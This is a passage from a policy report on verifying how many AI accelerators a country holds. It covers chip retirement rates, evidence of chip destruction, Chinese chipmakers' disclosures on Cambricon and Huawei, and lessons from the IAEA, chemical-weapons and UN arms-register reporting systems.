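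Titan's operators shut it down because a newer machine was a better use of money, though most of its remaining GPUs presumably still worked. Operators can therefore retire thousands of chips on the same day, which a steady failure rate can't account for.

### One million chips after five years

Suppose a company sells 200,000 accelerators to one country at the start of each year for five years, and none leave the country. If a fixed share *r* of the surviving chips retires each year, the stock at the end of the fifth year is

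*200,000 × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + (1 − r)⁴ + (1 − r)⁵]*

The table uses Titan's 3.5% as the lower rate and Meta's 9% as the higher one, treating every failure as a retirement. The last row shows the pessimistic case, in which every chip is retired at three years old. In the right-hand column, the total is still one million but sales double each year, which is closer to the AI industry's recent growth.

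| Assumption | Left after steady sales | Left after doubling sales |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% retire each year | 900,000 | 937,000 |
| 9% retire each year | 760,000 | 845,000 |
| All retire at three years | 400,000 | 774,000 |

With steady sales, the two annual rates give stocks that differ by about 140,000 chips. The gap narrows to about 92,000 when sales grow fast, because a larger share of the chips is new.

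If a state had bought a million chips and 900,000 still worked, it could declare 760,000 and say that the other 240,000 had worn out. The sales ledger would show a million either way, and the state could cite a published failure rate of 9% a year. It could then hide 140,000 working chips without forging any invoices. Better failure statistics would help a little, but the differences within Titan suggest that no single rate would fit a whole country. Inspectors would need a list of the retired chips, with evidence of what happened to each one.

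### Proof that a chip is gone

If a chip is falsely reported as scrapped, the report explains its absence from the register, so the register and the sales records appear to agree. Such chips would be a convenient supply for a hidden data center or for a large collection of chips scattered across many small rooms, both of which Baker and colleagues want inspectors to rule out.

A disposal firm could cheat even if the government did not. With a contract to shred a thousand A100s, it could make far more by selling them and issuing the certificate anyway. Tom's Hardware puts the eBay seller's A100s at roughly $24 million, or $2,500 each. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* gives an asking price of 134,000 yuan, or just under $20,000, for a single A100. The Chinese card has twice the memory, and neither figure is a confirmed sale, but the difference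 is still large. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

Resale prices can help inspectors judge an owner's claim that it destroyed its chips. An owner who says it destroyed working H100s when they were selling for more than half their original price should have a good reason for not selling them. For a military laboratory, that reason might be secrecy. Mass scrapping would be easier to believe during a glut, when used chips would sell for less.

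A disposal certificate normally gives a date and a quantity, and may list serial numbers. But someone can copy serial numbers from labels without destroying anything. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers. Someone could put similar stickers on worthless boards and shred them to make working equipment appear destroyed.

For stronger proof of destruction, the owner could send inspectors the chips' serial numbers beforehand and keep the chips in sealed storage until the inspectors arrive. The inspectors would switch on each working chip, have it sign a random number with its secret key, and then watch the shredder destroy the package that holds the processor and memory. They would need to attend all of the shredding, because a dishonest owner could otherwise shred dummies while they were away. Nvidia could then add the key to a list of dead chips.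 If that key ever signed anything again, for example in a location check, the claim that the chip had been destroyed would be false.

Broken chips are harder to verify, since many can't sign anything. Inspectors could compare the markings on the package with the maker's records and X-ray a sample to confirm that the packages contain real processors. They could also check whether the number of chips reported broken is plausible. At a failure rate of 3.5% a year, a stock of 900,000 would produce about 31,500 dead chips annually, so a claim of 100,000 would need an explanation, such as a fire or a bad production batch.

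Inspectors can't witness the destruction of chips scrapped before the agreement, but the owner may still have the disposal firm's invoice, its own write-off entry and a record of the recycler's payment for the metal. Inventory scans like Titan's would be better evidence, because a serial number that appears in a June scan can't belong to a chip shredded in March. If an owner has only a certificate, inspectors should record those chips as unaccounted for and keep them in the count.

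## What do Chinese chipmakers disclose about their own output?

The sales records of Nvidia and its server builders contain nothing about an accelerator that a Chinese company designs and sells to a Chinese customer. Such chips are now a large part of what China buys. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, the research firm IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, of which 1.65 million came from Chinese makers. (A card is a circuit board that usually carries one accelerator.)

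How much a chipmaker publishes depends mainly on whether it has sold shares to the public. The shipment figures in the table are IDC's, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. Those marked "about" come from IDC's rounded percentages.

| Maker | Cards shipped in 2025 | Whose accounts cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | Its own; unlisted, but publishes group accounts |
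| T-Head | 265,000 | Alibaba's, for the whole group |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | Baidu's, for the whole group |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | Its own; listed in Shanghai |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | Its own; listed in Shanghai |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | Its own; listed in Shanghai, preparing to list in Hong Kong |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | Its own; listed in Hong Kong |
| All others | about 143,000 | Varies |

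The last row presumably includes Moore Threads, which listed in Shanghai in 2025 and also plans to list in Hong Kong, according to TrendForce. It probably also includes Biren, which chose to list in Hong Kong, and Enflame, which has applied to list in Shanghai.

Listed companies publish an audited annual report and a half-year report, which may be unaudited, as MetaX's *2026年半年度报告* is. A company applying to list must answer the exchange's questions, which can bring out information it might not have volunteered. The Shanghai exchange sent Enflame its questions in February 2026, and the company replied in April with help from its bank, lawyers and accountants. The reply, *审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), opens with a chapter on products and competition.

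### Cambricon's unit count

Cambricon, a Beijing company, includes a table in its annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026), showing how many chips it made, sold and had left. Nvidia doesn't publish these figures.

| "Smart chips and boards" | Units in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 127,673 | +410% |
| Sold | 117,436 | +202% |
| In stock at year end | 857,057 | +0.6% |

One row of the table covers every kind of chip Cambricon makes, from data-center accelerators to small "edge" chips for devices outside data centers. The report lists the company's Siyuan 100, 220, 270, 290 and 370 chips but omits the 590, although Epoch AI attributes essentially all of Cambricon's AI chip revenue since 2024 to the 590. It is also unclear from the note under the table whether the row includes chips sold inside Cambricon's own servers.

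Epoch AI used the growth rates to calculate that Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 39,000. To separate the Siyuan 590s from the edge chips, it assumed that 25,000 of the chips sold were 590s and the other 14,000 or so were edge chips. The edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 470 yuan each. At the same price, the 2025 edge revenue of 3.39 million yuan would represent about 7,200 chips, leaving about 110,200 Siyuan 590s. The assumption about edge chips has little effect on this count, which would be only 7% higher if Cambricon had sold none.

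### Revenue against the stated volume

Cambricon publishes a volume figure that can be used to check the usual method of estimating volume by dividing revenue by price. Its cloud products (data-center accelerators and servers built around them) brought in 6.48 billion yuan, or about $940 million, in 2025. Press reports that September put the market price of a Siyuan 590 at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan.

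| Assumed price, yuan | Chips | Compared with 110,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 81,000 | −27% |
| 70,000 | 92,500 | −16% |
| 60,000 | 108,000 | −2% |
| 46,560 (the 2024 average) | 139,000 | +26% |

An analyst who used the middle of the reported price range would have undercounted the chips by about a sixth, and one who used the previous year's price would have overcounted them by a quarter. The average price that fits is about 58,800 yuan, but calculating it requires the unit count.

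Epoch AI suggests that the price rose because Cambricon had given its main customer a steep discount in 2024. That customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, accounted for 79% of revenue. According to independent reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 chips, which is 80% of the 2024 count of 25,000 and supports that count.

IDC's figure of 116,000 cards for 2025 is within about 1% of Cambricon's total. This match supports Cambricon's total only if IDC didn't take its figure from the company.

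### 857,057 chips in stock

The stock figure is the easiest to misread. If all 857,057 units in stock were Siyuan 590s, each worth about 0.26 H100-equivalents, they would come to more than 220,000 H100-equivalents, over six times what Cambricon sold in 2024 and 2025 together. A reader who took the table at face value might conclude that China had a large undeclared reserve of accelerators in Cambricon's warehouse.

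Cambricon's inventory accounts rule this out. At the end of 2024, when the stock was almost as large, the company valued all its finished goods at 36 million yuan after write-downs, an average of 42 yuan per chip. Nearly all the chips must be old and cheap. Many are probably edge chips such as the Siyuan 220, of which Cambricon has sold over a million.

The same accounts show roughly what happened to the chips that Cambricon made in 2025 but didn't sell. The cost of its cloud products came to about 26,300 yuan per Siyuan 590 sold. Its stock of finished goods, before write-downs, grew by 281 million yuan during the year, enough for about 10,700 chips at that cost. Goods it had shipped but not yet counted as sales rose from almost nothing to 130 million yuan, enough for about 4,900 more.

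| Likely fate of the chips made in 2025 | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold | 110,200 |
| Sent out but not yet counted as sold | 4,900 |
| Added to finished goods | 10,700 |
| Total | 125,800 |
| Production that Cambricon reported | 127,673 |

The total is within 2% of the reported production. Some of that agreement is luck, since the average cost includes server parts and the calculation relies on Epoch AI's estimate of Siyuan 590 sales. But a company that invented its production figure would have to make it fit both its inventory accounts and its revenue, and an auditor would have to miss the deception.

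The 4,900 chips might already have been in a customer's building while Cambricon's sales figure still left them out. That would be a problem on the date of a baseline declaration, because China should count chips that are already there.

Cambricon also held 4.7 billion yuan of raw materials and goods in processing at the end of 2025, up from 1.8 billion a year earlier. At the 2025 cost per chip, that would be enough for roughly 177,000 more Siyuan 590s. These supplies wouldn't belong on a register of accelerators, but Cambricon could turn them into finished chips soon after China had declared its stock.

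Zheng (2026), in *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double*, reports that Cambricon's revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2026, so it must have exceeded 5.76 billion yuan. That is equivalent to at least 98,000 chips at the 2025 average price. Bloomberg has reported a target of 500,000 chips for the year, but only up to 300,000 of those would be Siyuan 590s and the newer 690s. Treating all 500,000 as 590s could considerably overstate the computing power Cambricon produces.

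### Five customers, no names

Five customers accounted for 89% of Cambricon's revenue in 2025. Cambricon discloses the total revenue from all five and the individual amounts for four of them, so we calculated the fifth by subtraction. We calculated the last column by assuming that each customer paid the average price.

| Customer | Purchases, million yuan | Share of revenue | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
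| First | 1,703 | 26% | 29,000 |
| Second | 1,401 | 22% | 24,000 |
| Third | 1,238 (by subtraction) | 19% | 21,000 |
| Fourth | 764 | 12% | 13,000 |
| Fifth | 655 | 10% | 11,000 |

The third customer is a long-term partner and the other four were new in 2025. Cambricon names none of the five. Its customers include server builders, so some of the five may not be end users. Cambricon counts companies under common control as one customer unless their only link is a shared state asset-management agency, so two state-owned telecom companies could appear as separate customers.

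Shanghai's standard report format includes a section on information withheld as state or commercial secrets. Cambricon ticked the box to show that it had withheld something, and explained that publication could hurt its business and harm the interests of the company and others concerned. That sounds like commercial secrecy, but it didn't specify which information it had left out or which kind of secret was involved. Its largest supplier, which received 55% of its spending on purchases, is also anonymous, and a company in which it invested 60 million yuan appears only as "investee company A". (It does name several firms that hold its deposits, including the operator of a Beijing science park.)

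Sales totals include sales to customers the chipmaker doesn't name. If a military laboratory bought 5,000 Siyuan 590s, those chips should be among the 117,436 sold. Inspectors could use that total to test China's declaration without knowing the buyer, though they couldn't use it to find the laboratory.

Cambricon's accounts leave less doubt than Nvidia's about which country the chips are in. Its revenue from outside mainland China was 67,082 yuan in 2025, a little more than the average price of one chip. Chinese customers could still install some of their chips abroad, but a declaration by China should account for nearly all of Cambricon's recent sales, either by listing the chips as on its territory or by explaining where they went.

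### Mixed products and sales within a group

Other makers' revenue is harder to convert into a chip count. Hygon sells ordinary server processors as well as accelerators (which it calls DCUs), according to its *2025年年度报告* (2026), so dividing its total revenue by the price of an accelerator would greatly overstate the number of accelerators sold. AMD's accounts have the same problem.

Moore Threads shows that even revenue growth can be a poor guide to growth in the number of chips sold. Its revenue rose by 147% in the first half of 2026, to 1.74 billion yuan, while its gross profit rose by only 104%, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Its gross margin therefore fell from about 69% to 57%. The number of chips it sold would have grown faster than revenue if it cut its prices, but could have grown more slowly if it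 moved to larger products that cost more to make.

T-Head and Kunlunxin supply some of their chips to their parent groups. When T-Head supplies chips to Alibaba's cloud business, Alibaba removes the sale from its consolidated revenue. Cloud customers pay Alibaba for computing time, but that revenue doesn't show how many of the chips they use are T-Head's. By IDC's count, the two companies together shipped 381,000 cards in 2025, more than three times as many as Cambricon.

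A listed company can have a milder version of this problem if it sells to its own shareholders or to firms it has invested in. These sales may involve real deliveries, but the buyer has less reason to insist on a market price or refuse chips it doesn't need. Cambricon reported that none of its five largest customers was a related party.

### Estimates for Huawei

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, publishes the least about its accelerators. TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in 2015 annual report* (2026), which covers the 2025 report despite its title, reports group revenue of 880.9 billion yuan and more than 36 million devices running Huawei's newest operating systems, but gives no count of Ascend chips. Nobody could work one out from group revenue either, because 800,000 Ascends at Cambricon's average price would bring in about 47 billion yuan, only 5% of the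 total.

Epoch AI therefore builds its estimate from those of other analysts. The two main models are the 910B and the faster 910C. For 2024, the Chinese news site 36Kr reported shipments of roughly 400,000 910Bs, SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein put the figure at 450,000, and the Financial Times put it at 200,000. Only SemiAnalysis had a number for the 910C, about 50,000. Epoch AI settled on 400,000 for the 910B and 50,000 for the 910C.

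The estimates for 2025 differ more. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910B is equivalent to about 0.35 H100s and a 910C to about 0.77. The last column shows each estimate converted to H100-equivalents at those ratios.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
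| Bloomberg | | about 300,000 | | |
| US Commerce Department | | | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| IDC | | | 812,000 | |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis and Bernstein differ by about 13% on the number of chips, but Bernstein's estimate implies 30% less computing power because it includes fewer 910Cs. Epoch AI leans towards SemiAnalysis, whose work is much more detailed. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, which excludes both the total implied by Bernstein's chip mix and the Commerce Department's total. That interval seems too narrow, given that Huawei publishes no unit figures.

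The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may be consistent with the other figures. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China. Until the United States tightened its rules, Huawei relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported high-bandwidth memory. If the department left out chips with imported dies, both 200,000 and 800,000 could be about right.

The distinction would help an inspector because TSMC's production records could then set an upper limit on one part of Huawei's output, even if they named a different customer. The equivalent records for a chip made entirely in China would belong to a Chinese foundry, which the declaring government has power over. Public research doesn't make up for this. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a cross-check of chip sales against the supply of wafers, packaging and memory, but only for Nvidia,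 AMD, Google and Amazon.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

A listed chipmaker usually benefits from appearing large. Cambricon raised 3.985 billion yuan in October 2025 by selling new shares at 1,195 yuan each, and strong sales make it easier to get a high share price. Chinese policy favours domestic chips, so a maker that seems able to replace Nvidia may also win more orders and support. Huawei has a similar reason to let high estimates of its output circulate among buyers who doubt that it can deliver.

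Chinese chipmakers' reasons for secrecy mostly apply to the names of their suppliers and customers. The United States has put Cambricon and some of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and Cambricon warns investors that this threatens its supplies. Naming a foundry or a large customer could expose that company to American pressure too. Hiding output would be harder, because a publicly traded company that left out chip sales would also have to leave out the revenue from them or invent another source for it.

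The existing filings, which companies wrote for investors before any agreement, are therefore more likely to omit names than to understate totals by much. But if an agreement required China to declare its chips, its government would have a reason to want low figures and the power to ask companies for them. An American agency also has a reason to favor a low estimate of Huawei's output, since it makes export controls look effective.

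### How much of China's stock the filings cover

Cambricon's 116,000 cards were 7% of Chinese makers' 2025 shipments and 3% of all cards in IDC's count. Adding Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raises those shares to 19% and 8%. Even if every maker in the "all others" row were publicly listed and published a unit table as good as Cambricon's, the filings would cover only 28% of Chinese makers' shipments and 11% of IDC's count.

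Nvidia and AMD shipped most of the rest. IDC attributes 2.2 million cards to Nvidia, but these can't all have been powerful accelerators. Nvidia's H20 revenue in the spring of 2025 was $4.6 billion, which corresponds to about 400,000 chips, and its H20 sales to China then almost stopped. The other cards were probably slower models, older stock or chips that came through unofficial channels.

Computing power is a better measure than the number of cards, and by that measure Huawei's share is larger and Cambricon's is about the same. Epoch AI's figures put Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 at about 710,000 H100-equivalents, roughly two-thirds of the million or so that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Cambricon's Siyuan 590s come to about 35,000, or 3%. Counting smuggled chips would lower both shares. Counting Ascends from before 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves out, would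 also lower Cambricon's.

The market researchers also disagree about how many chips China makes. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese makers will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million. DIGITIMES must be using a narrower definition or a lower estimate for Huawei, because IDC's figures for Huawei and Cambricon alone add up to 928,000, already more than DIGITIMES's implied total.

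Imports should make up a smaller share of the chips China adds from now on. TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market. That would be over a million accelerators in one year, but Huawei doesn't publish a count of them.

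## How have other arms agreements matched exporters' and importers' reports?

Chipmakers write their accounts for investors, and some, like Huawei, publish very little. Several arms agreements instead get their evidence about trade from governments. The exporting and importing states each report the same transfer to an international body, which compares the two reports. If a state omits an import, the exporter's report should reveal it. But the comparison misses any transfer that both governments omit, and it also flags honest mistakes.

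### Both ends of a uranium shipment

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. To account for this material, the IAEA and the state divide nuclear sites into material balance areas, where operators record what enters and leaves.

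When an enrichment plant in one country ships a cylinder of low-enriched uranium to a fuel factory in another, the exporting state reports the shipment to the IAEA in an inventory change report, due within 30 days of the end of the month. The importing state reports the receipt in the same way. The report form has fields for both the shipper and the receiver, so the agency can match the two reports. If the receipt never appears, the agency asks both states why.

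Even honest reports rarely agree to the gram, because each plant makes its own measurements. INFCIRC/153 defines the shipper/receiver difference as the quantity the shipping area states for a batch minus the quantity the receiving area measures. If the enrichment plant reports 1,540.0 kilograms of uranium and the fuel factory measures 1,538.2, the difference is 1.8 kilograms.

Whether 1.8 kilograms matters depends on how well the plants can measure. If each plant's measurement has a standard error of 0.8 kilograms and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

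*√(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.1 kilograms*

A difference of 1.8 kilograms is about 1.6 times the standard error, which is unremarkable. A difference of 10 kilograms would be nearly nine times the standard error and would need an explanation.

Small differences can also add up. If 50 cylinders in a row each arrived 1.8 kilograms short, an inspector who checked each one separately would not notice a problem, but the total shortfall would be 90 kilograms. Random errors over 50 cylinders should mostly cancel out, leaving a standard error of only about 8 kilograms, so either one plant's scale is wrong or someone is taking uranium.

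The IAEA keeps states' reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many mismatches it finds or what caused them. The best-known case in which a missing receipt exposed a diversion is older than INFCIRC/153. In November 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate and never delivered it. Euratom, the European nuclear agency, found out months later, much too late to stop the ship, when the intended recipient in Milan said it had received nothing. According to later accounts, the cargo went to Israel.

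The system missed Iran's 1991 import of natural uranium from China, for example. Iran did not report the import to the IAEA, which made the failure public in June 2003. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the agency apparently had no export report that would have revealed the omission. Even if INFCIRC/153's advance-notice rule had applied to China, the shipment would have been too small to require notice. The rule covers transfers above one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights material by its enrichment and equals 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and Iran imported about 1.3 tonnes. Iran still had to report that it had received the uranium.

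### Counting centrifuge parts

Comprehensive agreements deal mainly with nuclear material. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA wanted to know about equipment too, and its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), or INFCIRC/540, gave it a way to find out. The protocol is a closer precedent for accelerators because many of the goods it lists are manufactured items that officials can count, such as reactor pressure vessels and the rotor tubes of gas centrifuges.

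Under the IAEA Additional Protocol, states report their exports of listed items every quarter. For each export, the exporting state gives the item, the quantity, the export date and where in the receiving state the buyer intends to use it. The importing state reports only if the IAEA asks it to confirm what the exporter said. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) explains that the information is meant to help the agency judge whether a state's declarations are consistent and complete.

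The "location of intended use" would be valuable to record for chips because it is more specific than a ship-to country and doesn't depend on who paid. It is still only an intention on the day of export, as with Company-1's servers in the Supermicro case.

Asking the importer only to confirm exporters' reports saves a lot of paperwork, but it shows the importer what the agency already knows. If the IAEA asks a state to confirm that it received 500 rotor tubes, the state can agree and say nothing about another 300 from a supplier who didn't report them. Inspectors would learn more by getting the importer's full list first.

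A confirmation request might have caught a diversion that happened before the protocol existed. In 1983 Norway allowed the sale of 15 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need, to a West German broker, who had it flown to Switzerland and on to India. Norwegian investigators worked out the route about five years later. Heavy water is on the protocol's list, so under today's rules Norway would report the export and the IAEA could ask Germany whether it had arrived. The agency doesn't publish the results of such requests, so outsiders can't tell whether they have exposed a similar case.

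The protocol also covers some goods that never cross a border. According to Goodman and Stern, states report every year on the scale of operations at each site that carries out certain listed activities, including making centrifuge components. A chip agreement would need similar reports for Huawei, since an Ascend chip made and sold in China would never appear in an export report. It would also need an easy way to update its list of accelerator models. The protocol's annexes date from 1997, but a list of accelerator models would be out of date within a year or two.

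### Enquiries that never became sales

In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship stopped that was carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. The parts belonged to the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer. Malaysia had no additional protocol at the time, so it had no duty to report the export, and comparing government reports would not have revealed it.

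The IAEA responded by seeking information from the companies that smugglers try to buy from. With their governments' agreement, companies voluntarily tell the agency about suspicious purchase enquiries and orders they have refused. Georgia Tech's page on Matti Tarvainen, who ran this work, lists a talk titled "IAEA Outreach Programme to Collect Safeguards Relevant Trade Data".

A single enquiry usually means little. An unknown trading company may ask a German pump maker for 200 vacuum pumps and refuse to name the user. If a Japanese valve maker gets an enquiry from the same address that month, the IAEA may see signs of an enrichment plant by comparing the two enquiries, though each company knows only about its own product.

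No transfer has taken place when a buyer enquires, so there is nothing to reconcile. A buyer who asks ten suppliers for the same 200 pumps could also look like a buyer of 2,000. Enquiries are still useful because they show inspectors which companies and countries to examine, and the same would be true for accelerators. Supermicro's held shipments to Company-1 are the kind of information such a programme would be meant to collect, though one that relies on voluntary reporting might never have received it.

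### Seven chemical transfers in ten

The best public evidence on how well two governments' reports agree comes from declarations of trade in chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses in larger quantities. Each year, every member state declares how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it exported to and imported from every other country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, then compares the exporter's figures with the importer's.

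The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) records a "transfer discrepancy" when the exporting and importing states' declarations differ by more than a set threshold, or when only one state declares a transfer above it. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives the OPCW's figures for 2019. The 2023 figures come from the OPCW's annual report (2025).

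| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers declared | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Above the threshold | 817 | 807 |
| With a discrepancy | 581 | 567 |
| Discrepancies as a share of those above the threshold | 71% | 70% |
| States involved in discrepancies | 92 | 89 |

The system has been running since 1997, and exporters' and importers' reports still don't match for 70% of the transfers large enough to test. The Stimson Center's *MATCH 2.0* (2025), which also attributes its figure to the OPCW, gives 75% for 2023, but it may be using a different reporting year. With either figure, the rate has hardly changed.

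The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes of discrepancies, which are mostly mundane. Officials type the wrong number, or declare litres as kilograms. Some countries use a comma as the decimal mark and read "1,500 tonnes" as 1.5 tonnes. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January produces two discrepancies, one in each year, even though both governments reported it correctly.

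Two states' declarations can differ even when both follow the rules. The convention requires states to declare certain mixtures only if they contain more than 30% of the listed chemical, but a state may set a stricter limit. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter uses a 10% limit and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importer uses a 30% limit and declares 21 tonnes, which leaves a discrepancy of 4.8 tonnes.

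In another example, State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to State B, but State B declares only 20. State A then finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different chemical. It corrects its figure to 35 tonnes, which reduces the gap between the two declarations from 35 tonnes to 15. The OPCW no longer counts this as a discrepancy because the threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes, although nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes.

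That tolerance keeps the workload down, but it is large. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is a Schedule 3 chemical, and almost 30 tonnes of it could go missing between two countries in a year without a recorded discrepancy. Half of the transfers declared for 2023 were below the threshold.

The OPCW's published totals don't show how many discrepancies had an innocent explanation, so they leave unclear whether matching reports has ever caught a violator. Its list of causes has no entry for diversion, but it has one called "not identified", for cases in which a state has checked its figures and found nothing wrong. A diverted shipment could easily be recorded under that entry. The Stimson Center says that in many cases the figures are never reconciled, which leaves a risk that someone has diverted the missing chemicals to make weapons.

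Clerical errors surely explain most of the 567 discrepancies. Similarly, 108 of the OPCW's 200 inspections of chemical plants in 2024 ended with a recommendation to add information to a declaration, but none recorded an "uncertainty" about compliance. Such errors still make a real violation harder to find. Even if ten of the discrepancies were diversions, officials would have to check an average of 57 to find each one.

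Syria is the clearest case of an incomplete chemical declaration. By the end of 2023 it had amended its first declaration 19 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, work on five chemical agents and a substantial amount of munitions. The OPCW (2024) credits these amendments to consultations its staff had held with the Syrian authorities since 2014, not to trade matching. Of the 24 issues the staff had raised, only four were resolved.

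### Twenty-eight out of twenty-nine

Exporters' and importers' reports match far more often for Schedule 1 chemicals. States declared 29 transfers for 2023. Both the sending and receiving states reported 28 of them, and only the receiving state reported the other.

Schedule 1 reports match more often partly because there are so few transfers. The test is also easier, because the Schedule 1 figure shows only whether both states reported a transfer, not whether their quantities agreed. But the procedure differs too. Both states must notify the OPCW of each Schedule 1 transfer at least 30 days in advance, so officials deal with one named shipment while the people responsible for it still remember it. For Schedules 2 and 3, companies report to their national authority, which sends the OPCW yearly totals for each chemical and country. By the time the OPCW finds a gap of 35 tonnes, it may be the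 sum of a dozen shipments by five companies.

In the Stimson Center's MATCH project, exporters, importers and governments share one digital ledger, which would let them find and correct mismatches before the national totals go to the OPCW. The Stimson Center (2023) tested the prototype on simulated problems, including customs unions, free trade zones and wrong chemical names. A shared ledger could remove many typing errors, but it wouldn't help with a company that enters a false buyer or stays off the ledger.

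### Tanks on a voluntary form

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly set up in 1991, is the weakest of these systems, but the goods it counts are the most like chips. The UN invites governments to report each year how many tanks, armoured vehicles, large artillery pieces, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and launchers they exported and imported. Participation peaked at more than 120 governments in the early 2000s and later fell by about half.

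Exporters' and importers' figures for tanks often disagree, even though tanks are large, expensive and easy to count. One government may count a vehicle when ownership passes to the buyer under the contract, and the other when the vehicle arrives. They may also disagree about whether an armoured recovery vehicle is a tank. In many mismatches, one of the two didn't report at all. Nobody has a duty to resolve mismatches, and they aren't violations, because the register sets no limit on anyone's arsenal.

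The reporting form does suit goods that travel indirectly, because it has columns for the state of origin and any intermediate location as well as the exporter and final importer. It could clearly record the shipment of a server with Taiwanese chips from California through Singapore to Malaysia.

China also stopped reporting to the register for about a decade, starting in the late 1990s, because the United States had included its own arms sales to Taiwan. Taiwan exports far more AI servers than most UN members, so a system that matched only the reports of recognised states would miss a central part of the supply chain. Negotiators would need some arrangement for Taiwanese records before they settled any technical question.

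### Accelerators on the same forms

Accelerators are in several ways easier to match than uranium or chemicals. They are counted in whole numbers, so the two sides need no allowance for measurement error. They also have serial numbers, so if the two reports differ by 15 GPUs, the records can show which 15. Most of those GPUs will still exist a year later and could be found, whereas a factory may have used up a missing chemical by the time anyone asks about it.

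Most of the clerical problems would carry over, though.

| Problem in chemical declarations | Equivalent for accelerators |
|---|---|
| One state declares litres and the other kilograms | One state counts servers or racks and the other counts GPUs |
| The exporter declares a 58-tonne mixture, the importer declares its two ingredients, and the OPCW records three discrepancies | The exporter declares superchips and the importer declares the GPUs and processors in them |
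| The cargo is at sea on 31 December | The servers are in the air on the date of the baseline declaration |
| A state applies the reporting threshold to each company instead of to the national total | Fifty resellers each import one server and none has to report it |
| The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | The exporter names the country of the freight hub |
| A government doesn't know what moves through its free port | Servers wait in a bonded warehouse that no register covers |

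Serial numbers would settle most of these quickly, but only if both governments collected them. If states reported yearly totals by country, their figures for accelerators would probably match about as poorly as their figures for chemicals. The accelerator trade has the same mix of small traders, transit hubs and vague customs codes, whereas uranium mostly moves between a few hundred licensed sites that are already regulated. A chip agreement would work better if it copied the rules for uranium and Schedule 1 chemicals and required both sides to report every large delivery.

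The nuclear rules also specify when responsibility for a shipment passes from the exporting state to the importing state, so that one of them always has to account for it. Without such a rule, each state could truthfully say that a server in transit belongs on the other's register.

Resale is harder to detect by matching reports. Taiwan's export report and Malaysia's import report could have matched perfectly for the Gigabyte rack that turned up in Shanghai, but its later move to China would have produced no reports if neither Malaysia nor China knew of it. IAEA inspectors would have the same problem with uranium if they only matched transfers, but safeguards also require each site to count its stock regularly and compare the count with its books. The agency calls any gap "material unaccounted for". With regular counts of accelerators, Malaysia would have found the rack missing at the next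 one, provided somebody had kept a register of who held it.

Even a complete count of chips would not show who uses them remotely. A reactor needs its uranium on site and an army needs its tanks where it fights, but a Chinese developer can rent GPUs in Johor without causing any mismatch between reports and counts. None of these four systems collects anything like the rental records that would identify the developer.

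## Can chipmakers be made to show inspectors their customer records?

A government can report its companies' chip shipments to inspectors only if it can get the details from those companies. The US government has broad power to demand Nvidia's records, but the records lack some of the information inspectors need, and American law makes it hard to pass them to a foreign or international body.

### Five years of export papers

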